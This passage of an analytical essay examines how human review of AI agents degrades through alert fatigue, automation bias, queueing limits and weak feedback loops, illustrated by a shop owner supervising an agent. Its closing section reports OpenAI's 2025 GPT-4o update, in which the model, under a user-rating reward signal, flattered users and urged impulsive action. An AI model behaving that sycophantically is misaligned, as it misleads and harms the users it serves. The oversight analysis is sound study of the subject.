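Medical software is a closer match in one respect, because its alerts interrupt people during other work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what is useful. The other was desensitisation, their term for a response that fades with exposure. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians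 in and around New York, covering nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. When they followed six newly introduced reminders, they found an early peak followed by a decline in only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and the season probably explains that drop. But in an earlier trial they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

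On this evidence, an agent that asks too many uninformative questions may harm careful review more than one whose requests have simply become familiar. But the main result compares clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show that any one person's attention declined. Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation. Nor does the acceptance rate measure how often clinicians catch real problems, because they often have good reason to dismiss an alert, and the study couldn't separate justified dismissals from careless ones.

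Some people turn alerts off altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and reported that nurses sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off after too many false ones. Programmers who run a coding agent in bypass mode similarly turn off its requests for approval.

### Agreeing with the agent

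Automation bias might explain why Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. It is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and it can affect anyone who trusts the system, even without repetition. Mitchell and colleagues link it to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval requests nearly always show the agent's decision first. For example, the agent shows the shop owner an order for forty boxes of envelopes and asks whether to continue, when she would have said four if it had asked how many she wanted.

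Mitchell and colleagues describe shortcuts that people use when they review the output of generative AI. Users take a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents trust that the agent will do what its plan says, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Expertise gives limited protection, especially when experts work slightly outside their field, as when a developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. These findings apply well to overseeing AI agents because they concern the same kind of software, but they show only that people use shortcuts, not that they miss errors as a result. *Looks Fine to Me*, described earlier, offers closer evidence of missed errors because its participants overlooked a defect.

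In signal detection terms, a user who trusts the agent shifts her criterion toward approval, because she treats the agent's proposal as evidence that the action is fine. If she then stops consulting anything else, her sensitivity, or ability to tell good actions from bad ones, also falls.

Competing goals can make review less careful even when the user doesn't trust the agent. A hospital worker in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained dismissing an alert that appeared on opening a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The alert might have been accurate. An agent's user, with her two jobs, is in a similar position. She feels the consequences of refusing immediately, but those of a miss later or never, so she may behave as if misses mattered little. That raises β even if she would weigh the consequences correctly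 when asked.

### Long watches and unused skills

A user who monitors an agent instead of approving each step faces vigilance decline, which means she notices less the longer she watches. The studies closest to her situation don't separate this decline from the effect of rare targets. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for targets over sessions of 7 to 15 minutes. They missed more when targets were rare, but their false alarms didn't change. If they had only become less willing to report a target, false alarms should have changed too, so they may also have become worse at spotting targets. However, there were so few false alarms that a small change would have been hard to detect. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that people in a simulated surveillance task with several cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

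Wandering attention is a plausible link between the two. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. This fits poorly with the pure criterion account, though the two may conflict less than they seem to. If the shop owner reads half of her requests with her usual care and approves the other half unread, her detection rate falls from 70% to 35%, her false-alarm rate from 3.7% to 1.8%, and her d′ from 2.3 to 1.7. Averaged over the month, she seems both more willing to approve requests and worse at telling good from bad, even though the only change is that she left half of them unread.

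Loss of skill is much slower. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes how, as a system does more of the work, its human operator loses the skill and the awareness of the situation needed to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, and point to developers who become distant from the code they have to review. People who use an agent from the start may never acquire the skill. The shop owner recognises forty boxes as a mistake because she has ordered envelopes for years. After two years of letting the agent order them, she may no longer know what a normal order or a fair price looks like, and reading each order carefully would not restore that knowledge.

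Most of the evidence for skill loss comes from other kinds of automation or from short studies of AI use, so it is unknown how quickly people who use agents lose the ability to review their work. The speed probably depends a good deal on the task. Someone who still serves customers every day will keep some sense of what sells, but serving them gives her no practice at reading invoices.

### Why the remedies differ

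If a reviewer can't tell good actions from bad, she needs better information or more knowledge. Telling her to be stricter only makes her refuse more of everything. At a d′ of 1.5, catching seven bad actions in ten instead of four would raise her false alarms from 7 to about 31 in 190 good actions. If she can tell them apart but has become too ready to approve, more detail in the request won't help much. She has to expect harm more often or take missing it more seriously.

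Expectations are hard to change. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over the effect of rarity, so resolving to be careful won't remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as one would expect from a remedy that shifts the criterion for reporting a target.

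Unequal rewards also helped people find rare targets in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, though rarity influenced them more strongly than reward did. A later approach scatters known targets through the task and tells searchers afterwards whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this reduced misses in a search for letters, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Practice on planted quantity errors might therefore do little to help an agent's user detect forged accounts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

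### Learning where to look

Much of this evidence also has a more optimistic interpretation. People have limited time, and it would be foolish to inspect the thousandth routine request as closely as the first. The apparent decline in care may reflect users learning which requests need close review.

The browser data offer some evidence that users don't respond to warnings indiscriminately. Chrome users treated different certificate errors differently, and those who left a page had usually spent longer on the warning than those who clicked through. When Firefox users opened the dialog for adding an exception, they unticked the default option to remember it 21% of the time, which is hard to do without looking. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians also discriminated between reminders. Clinicians who had dismissed the first reminder about a patient dismissed a repeat 88% of the time, compared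 with 52% for those who had accepted the first. The shift in criterion is also an adaptation, in the direction that is optimal under the formula for β.

So people do adapt, and this probably makes them better at catching frequent, recognisable mistakes. After catching two wrong quantities, the shop owner will look at the quantity field first. But she learns from mistakes that happen often and show up quickly, while the best criterion also depends on how much harm a miss would do. Players of the luggage game had adapted very well to the items they usually met, yet they still missed almost three-quarters of the rarest. A payment to a forged account is rare, looks like an ordinary payment and may take weeks to come to light, so she has almost nothing to learn from until it has happened.

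## How limited review time affects speed and safety

Even if the shop owner's attention never declined, she would have limited time each day to review her agent's requests. Her review capacity is the number of requests she can examine properly in a given time. When more arrive than that, she has to either let some wait, which slows the work, or read them faster, which reduces safety.

### How long a request waits

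Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate of the delay. Suppose requests arrive at an average rate of *L* an hour and one person can answer *M* an hour. In the simplest model, the mean time from a request's arrival to its answer, including the review itself, is

mean time to an answer = 1 / (*M* − *L*) hours

A reviewer who needs a minute for the average request can answer 60 an hour.

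| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |

Increasing the load from 54 to 59 requests an hour adds less than a tenth to the reviewer's work but makes the delay six times as long. Queues form even though she can keep up on average, because requests arrive unevenly and she can't use idle time to review requests that haven't arrived yet. At 60 or more requests an hour, the delays grow without limit.

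The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that one person answers them in order without a break. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare. Most of these assumptions are too optimistic for the shop owner, who stops reviewing whenever a customer comes in and gets a burst of requests when the agent starts on the morning's invoices.

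Uneven review times can matter as much as the average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the wait before a review starts is proportional to 1 + *c*². The term *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean, and the simplest model sets it to 1. Suppose 19 requests in 20 take the owner half a minute each, and the twentieth is a disputed invoice that takes 10.5 minutes. Her average is still one minute, but at 54 requests an hour, the mean time to an answer rises from 10 minutes to about 27 because other requests wait behind the disputed invoices.

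Bartolucci and Vivo use this to show how AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their hypothetical example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI it takes 51 minutes on average, but occasionally an error escapes review and needs a long repair later. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. With these numbers, AI shortens the wait only when the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

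An answer can also come too late to be useful. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for an answer with the time during which someone could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, human review is too slow for that kind of action, and the system must refuse it when nobody can answer in time. This prevents harm from unreviewed actions, but the task still fails, as it does when the owner misses her supplier's cut-off.

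The simple model also assumes that requests keep arriving no matter how many are already waiting. An agent that stops completely at each request can't build up a queue, because it proposes nothing more until the owner answers. Any delay in answering leaves the agent idle instead. The owner could use her time better by running several agents at once, up to the point where they start waiting for her.

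### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on how much attention it then needs. Applied to agents, their formula is

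agents per person = unattended time / attention time + 1

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one owner can keep five agents working, which is a fan-out of five. While she deals with one agent, the other four keep working, and by the time she has attended to those four, the first needs her again.

More autonomy doesn't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can work alone for longer but takes far more effort to instruct. An agent that runs for two hours but needs 40 minutes of briefing and checking each time has a fan-out of only four.

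The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the owner is busy every minute and that no two agents need her at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent takes up five minutes in every 25, or 20% of the owner's time, so she could supervise three agents and stay below 70%, but not four.

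Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the formula's attention time. If each agent waits five minutes on average before the owner gets to it, fan-out falls from five to three (20/10 + 1). When they applied the corrected formula to a simulation in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft, the predicted capacity dropped by up to 67%, and by 36% even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions. Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. An approval request alerts the owner, but an agent that is confidently doing the wrong task may not send one.

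Attention time also tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide this time into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing that as an instruction. They suspect working out the situation limits fan-out the most. The shop owner faces the same difficulty when she turns from a supplier's invoice to a customer's refund and has to remember what each agent was doing. The amount of work can also limit how many agents are useful, since a shop with two suppliers has little use for five ordering agents.

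Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with people who controlled simulated robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task. Banking Dive, covering a McKinsey report on banks, describes a near future in which one employee supervises 20 to 30 AI agents. If each of 20 agents needs five minutes of attention, each would have to run alone for 95 minutes at a time, or 19 minutes if each needs only one. Supervising that many agents therefore requires either very reliable agents or very short reviews.

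### When the reviewer hurries

Waiting times give a reviewer a strong reason to read faster. Suppose her agents send her 25 requests an hour. If she spends two minutes on each, the simplest queueing model predicts an average wait of 12 minutes for an answer. If she spends one minute, the average falls to less than two minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that reading less can be the right choice even for someone who weighs the costs correctly. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so the reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of containing an error is below

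threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

As the queue gets longer, reviewer time becomes scarcer, and the threshold of error risk below which drafts pass unchecked rises. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of an error without checking them, even though errors have become more frequent. This result is also theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters themselves.

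Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the damage more directly by making the reviewer less reliable after too many reviews. In the model, a program called a guard gives every proposed action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

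Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent to the person.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard allows dangerous actions itself if it sends the person too few requests, but if it sends too many, harmless ones use up the person's reliable reviews before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Sending fewer requests can catch more dangerous actions only if the guard's scores are better than chance. If the guard chose at random, sending more would always catch more on average, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five.

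The percentages come from a simulated reviewer, so they aren't estimates of what happens with real users. Turan, the sole author, assumed a fatigue curve for the reviewer and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from it. The simulation used only 125 actions, chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled them and classed two-thirds as needing approval or a block, a far larger share than a real user would see. Language models, not people, checked the labels by playing three raters with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even when they were fresh. The simulation shows how extra oversight can reduce safety, but finding out how often it does would require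 measuring fatigue in real reviewers.

### Two hundred actions a day

The rates from Anthropic's tester experiment allow a rough calculation without Turan's fatigue curve. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, two of them harmful, and the harmful ones are equally likely to come at any point. The user catches 17% of harmful actions in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. If she reviews all 200, she can expect to catch

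2 × (50/200 × 17% + 150/200 × 5%) = 0.16 harmful actions a day

Now suppose a filter sends her only 40 requests, which contain 80% of the harmful actions, and allows the other 160. All 40 fall within her better period, so she can expect to catch

2 × 80% × 17% = 0.27 harmful actions a day

She catches 70% more harmful actions while reading a fifth as much. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate to help. When she reviews everything, she catches an average of 8% of harmful actions, so the filter helps whenever it passes on more than 8/17, or 47%, of the harmful actions.

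Neither policy is safe, because about 1.84 harmful actions a day get through when she reviews everything and 1.73 when she uses the filter. Over a 30-day month, that is about 55 compared with 52. The filter allows 0.4 harmful actions a day without showing them to her, so even if she reviewed perfectly, one would get through every two and a half days on average.

The comparison also depends on how much her detection rate really drops. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between the testers who answered few prompts and those who answered many. If the real drop is smaller, the filter has to be better.

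| Detection rate after 50 requests | Harmful actions caught per day if she reviews everything | Share of harmful actions the filter must pass on to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | more than 47% |
| 10% | 0.24 | more than 69% |
| 17% (no drop) | 0.34 | no filter can do better |

The last row assumes that the user spends the same time on each request under both policies, so a filter can only reduce her chances to catch something. At a minute each, 200 requests take three hours and 20 minutes, and 40 take 40 minutes. If she used some of the time saved to read each request properly and caught half of the harmful actions she saw, she would catch 0.8 a day with the filter. More time might not help that much, since some requests don't contain the information she needs.

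### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change to the shared version, normally after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

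Active developers opened an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI accounts for only part of this increase; the study's main estimate is that it raised each developer's output by about 1.5 times. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end |
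|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having time for a fixed number of detailed reviews and passing the rest quickly. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, so the figures don't prove that reviewers became careless. The increase in changes that no person reviewed is clearer. Their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so there were roughly nine times as many.

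Review also slowed down before it became less common. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first saved edit to merging. That threshold later fell, but mostly because more changes bypassed detailed human review. For pull requests that a person had commented on, it rose from 63 hours to a peak of around 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and drew slightly more comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

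The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company. It should have risen if less human review had let many more serious mistakes through. Developers also weren't disproportionately likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

But flat revert rates can't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A change gets reverted only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Revert rates therefore miss undiscovered defects and code that is merely hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, which would hide a fall in quality elsewhere. Even if quality did hold up, it's unclear whether the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch or people had been catching little.

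The merge rate is just as hard to interpret. The share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%, though He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, or developers may have abandoned more of them.

The company is also an unusually favourable case, with generous AI budgets, many new projects and professional reviewers who could test a change before it took effect. The shop owner reviews her agent's work alone, and reverting a change can't recover a payment. The study is good evidence of what happens to extra output when review capacity doesn't keep up, but its reassuring revert rates may not apply to her business.

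### What review costs, and what a limit would do

Published figures for the cost of reviewing agents' work outside programming appear to be rare. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the language model. Halving the price of the model would therefore save 10% to 12.5% of those costs, while halving the oversight would save at least 35%. For agents that open accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the runs. McKinsey advises companies on such projects and doesn't explain how it arrived at the figures, so they are rough estimates at best. If they are roughly right, companies have a strong financial reason to cut human review, whether or not the review works. The shop owner doesn't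 get a bill for oversight, but it takes time she could spend with her customers.

Some proposals would limit how much work reviewers receive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how long people spend on them. When requests exceed the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, argues that such a cap makes them decide openly what to review instead of letting quality fall unnoticed. Its design sends the excess down a separate path, which needs its own limit to prevent a second queue.

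A shop with one owner can't add reviewers, so capping her reviews would mean pausing the agent. If it stops for the day after 40 requests, with no filter to select them, those requests contain an average of 0.4 harmful actions. At a detection rate of 17%, about 0.33 get through, compared with 1.84 when she reviews all 200 requests. Nearly all of this 82% reduction comes from the agent doing 80% less work.

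## Correcting and rating an agent's work

The shop owner would have less to review if the agent made each mistake only once. That requires her corrections to change what the agent does later, and many don't. She may keep a correction to herself, or the agent may misread it, lose it or apply it to the wrong cases.

### From a complaint to a changed agent

To correct the agent's stiff replies to customers with late parcels, the owner has to notice the fault, decide to report it and describe it. The system then has to interpret her description and apply it to later replies about late parcels, but not to letters to suppliers. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of the faults would lead to the right change. The 80% is made up to illustrate how quickly moderate losses compound.

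Some faults go uncorrected because users don't look closely enough. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced users, about their use of conversational AI. One participant checked only the high-level structure of an answer, and another admitted to copying answers without thinking when short of time.

People who notice a fault often don't report it. In the interviews, users commonly began by repeating or rephrasing the request. Others started a new conversation, switched to another product or fixed the work themselves. Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback. If the owner rewrites the stiff reply without reporting the fault, she gets a good email, but the agent may well write another stiff one tomorrow.

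Users can also struggle to put the fault into words. Several participants knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it, and feedback was often as vague as "Improve the flow". Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, an interface that lets users comment on particular passages and can ask them clarifying questions. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. On average, 91% of their messages giving feedback in FeedbackGPT were specific about what to change, compared with 66% in ChatGPT, and 58% referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32%. The messages weren't significantly clearer, though, and people wrote more than twice as much per message. They found it easier to give feedback in FeedbackGPT and felt better able to guide the AI, but rated the finished texts and their own productivity about the same with both systems.

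The system has to recognise that a message is feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, look for feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Newer models probably do better, but some messages are ambiguous even to a person. "Are you sure about the postage?" may be a complaint or a question. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, gives such a "nudge" less weight than a correction that asserts a defect.

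A system can understand a correction and still apply it too broadly or too narrowly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model sort real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and the model put only 47.9% in that group. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. If a developer trains on that message, other people may get vegan recipes they didn't ask for. If the system applies it only to that recipe, the user has to repeat herself next week. An agent that stores "offer free postage" in memory can also apply the correction too broadly, by making the offer to every customer whose parcel was on time.

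### When a correction is worth the effort

Writing a correction takes time now and saves time later if it works. As an illustration, and not a rule that anyone has fitted to data, a correction pays when

*q* × *k* × *v* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the correction sticks, *k* is how often the fault would otherwise recur, *v* is the time saved on each occasion, and *c* is the effort of correcting it now. Suppose the owner expects four more late parcels this month, fixing each reply by hand takes her 90 seconds, and explaining what she wants takes 60. If *q* is 0.5, she can expect to save 180 seconds, so the correction pays. If *q* is 0.1, she can expect to save only 36, and she does better to fix the draft and say nothing. The break-even point is a one-in-six chance.

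She has to estimate *q* from experience. Suppose she starts with a loose estimate of 0.5, as if she had seen one correction stick and one fail. After *n* ignored corrections in a row, a standard updating rule lowers her estimate to 1/(*n* + 2). After four, it is one in six, the expected saving no longer exceeds the effort, and she has no reason to write a fifth. An agent that ignores corrections therefore leads its user to stop giving them. If a later update makes the agent better at following corrections, she won't find out, because she no longer makes any. A developer who counts complaints will see them fall, just as they would if the agent had improved.

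The interviews fit this pattern. One participant gave up on feedback when the system got basic things wrong more than twice. Another said that if a type of task had taken seven prompts to get right, they probably wouldn't try it again. These are a few people's own accounts, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly users of agents give up.

The same rule helps explain why people would seldom bother with ratings. A thumbs-down takes only a second or two, but *q* is close to zero for the owner's drafts. Sharma and colleagues suggest showing users how developers use their feedback, which might at least make rating seem less pointless.

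However, the rule counts only time, and expensive mistakes are worth correcting even in an agent that rarely learns. Ordering forty boxes of envelopes instead of four costs the shop an extra $648, so a correction with even a one-in-ten chance of preventing one such order is worth about $65.

### Ratings, edits, corrections and behaviour

Researchers studied how people teach learning systems well before language-model agents existed. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) surveyed interactive machine learning, in which users correct a system, see how it changes, and correct it again. Users react in more varied ways to an agent that accepts any request, and the system has to work out which reactions it should learn from.

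| Type of feedback | How often it occurs | What it reveals | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Probably seldom, though published rates are scarce | Approval or disapproval, without a reason | People who rate aren't typical users |
| Edit | Whenever users repair the work themselves | The exact wording or code they wanted | One edit fits many possible preferences |
| Written correction | In a small share of all conversations, but often in long ones | What is wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Vague wording and unclear scope |
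| Other behaviour, such as rephrasing or leaving | Often | That something may be wrong | People also do it when nothing is wrong |

Estimates of how often users write feedback differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from about a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. They looked only at conversations that continued after the first answer, and many of these came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, which inflates the rate. They also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as feedback. Both results could be roughly right if most conversations contain no feedback, but users who continue after the first answer spend much of their time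 correcting problems.

Liu and colleagues also found that praise was rare. If the owner says nothing about a draft, she may be satisfied, may have missed a fault or may have given up on corrections. Ending a session early is no easier to interpret. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a model rated each session's success. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common problems was that the user interrupted the agent and ended the session before it delivered anything useful. Some of those users may have seen the agent going wrong, while others may have had to leave.

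Edits avoid part of the effort problem because the user makes them anyway, so *c* is close to zero. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed inferring a user's unstated preferences from her edits and using them in later drafts, though it tested the idea on simulated users. If the owner changes "We regret the delay" to "Sorry your parcel is late!", an agent might infer that she wants a friendlier tone. She might equally want shorter sentences, or the customer might be a friend.

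More recent studies have tracked what happens to agents' work in real projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final saved versions. The other 56% is a large source of potential feedback, but it can't be treated as an error rate because programmers also delete code that worked, for example when they were only trying out an idea.

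### Whether systems learn from what users write

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make good training material. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or working from the original request alone, and then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. The versions trained on answers rewritten using the complaints did better in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse in all four on a test of longer and more complex requests. They suggest that the harder requests were already well specified, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

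Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that feedback helps, but that the usual tests fail to detect the benefit. They asked models to improve answers in 1,000 real cases, with and without the user's feedback. A larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong model which version was better in the cases that were fixed only with feedback. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. A developer who relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that users' corrections are worthless.

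The results on real conversations are shaky, because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed with human checkers only slightly more than chance would predict. In a separate, more convincing test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a missing safety condition, so they knew what a correct repair looked like. The model judge's verdicts in this test agreed well with people's. Feedback raised the larger model's success from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The model judge still missed many repairs, choosing the corrected answer in 55% and 81% of the cases where only feedback had led to a fix.

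Feedback therefore seems to help a model fix its current answer, and a weaker model gains more. But neither study measured *q*, the chance that the same fault does not recur the next week, so an agent that fixes a stiff email after feedback could still write another one days later.

### Noise, context and changes of mind

The owner asks for friendlier replies on Monday, then rewrites a friendly draft in a formal tone on Friday. She may have been irritable, in which case the edit is noise and the agent should mostly ignore it. If she has decided that jokes make the shop look careless, she has changed her mind, and the agent should drop the old preference. Or Friday's customer may be a law firm, and she has always wanted formal letters to law firms. In that case, the agent needs to keep both preferences and learn when each applies.

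Repeated edits help an agent distinguish a change of mind from noise. Suppose 20% of a user's edits misrepresent what she wants, and the agent starts with a 5% chance that she has changed her mind. One contradictory edit raises that chance to 17%, and three in a row raise it to 77%. But if all three drafts were for law firms, the edits could be explained equally well by her wanting a formal tone only for law firms, and counting them won't show which explanation is right. The agent could ask whether she wants a formal tone for everyone from now on. Answering would take her a few seconds, but it would be one more request for her attention.

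Users can correct an agent often without changing what they want. *SWE-chat* sorts coding sessions by the user's behaviour, and its most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the agent but holds the same goal throughout. In "vibe coding" sessions, where users leave most of the coding to the agent, nitpickers made up 36.7% and "mind changers", who switch goals partway through, only 4.6%. These labels describe single sessions, so they can't show whether the same person applies a different standard a month later. There appear to be no studies in which users judge the same piece of agent work twice, some weeks apart.

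Sometimes a user who seems to have changed their mind is adding new information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, separates messages that push back against the agent's work from those that give the next step or add a fact the agent couldn't have known. "This customer is a law firm" would belong with the added facts. If a developer counted it as a correction, training would penalise the agent for a draft that was reasonable at the time. People also work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it step by step.

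Disagreement between users is a separate problem, and more data doesn't solve it. If 60% of shop owners prefer friendly replies and 40% prefer formal ones, a million ratings will measure the majority's preference precisely, but an agent that follows it will still use the wrong tone for 40% of owners. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default personality can suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

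### When approval becomes a training signal

Feedback affects far more people when a developer trains on it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight of each signal can determine which answer scores highest overall. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, the candid answer scores higher, 0.925 to 0.825, but if the two count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.3.

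OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

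OpenAI also put user approval ahead of expert testers' concerns when it released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. A trial that measures what users like is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please users.

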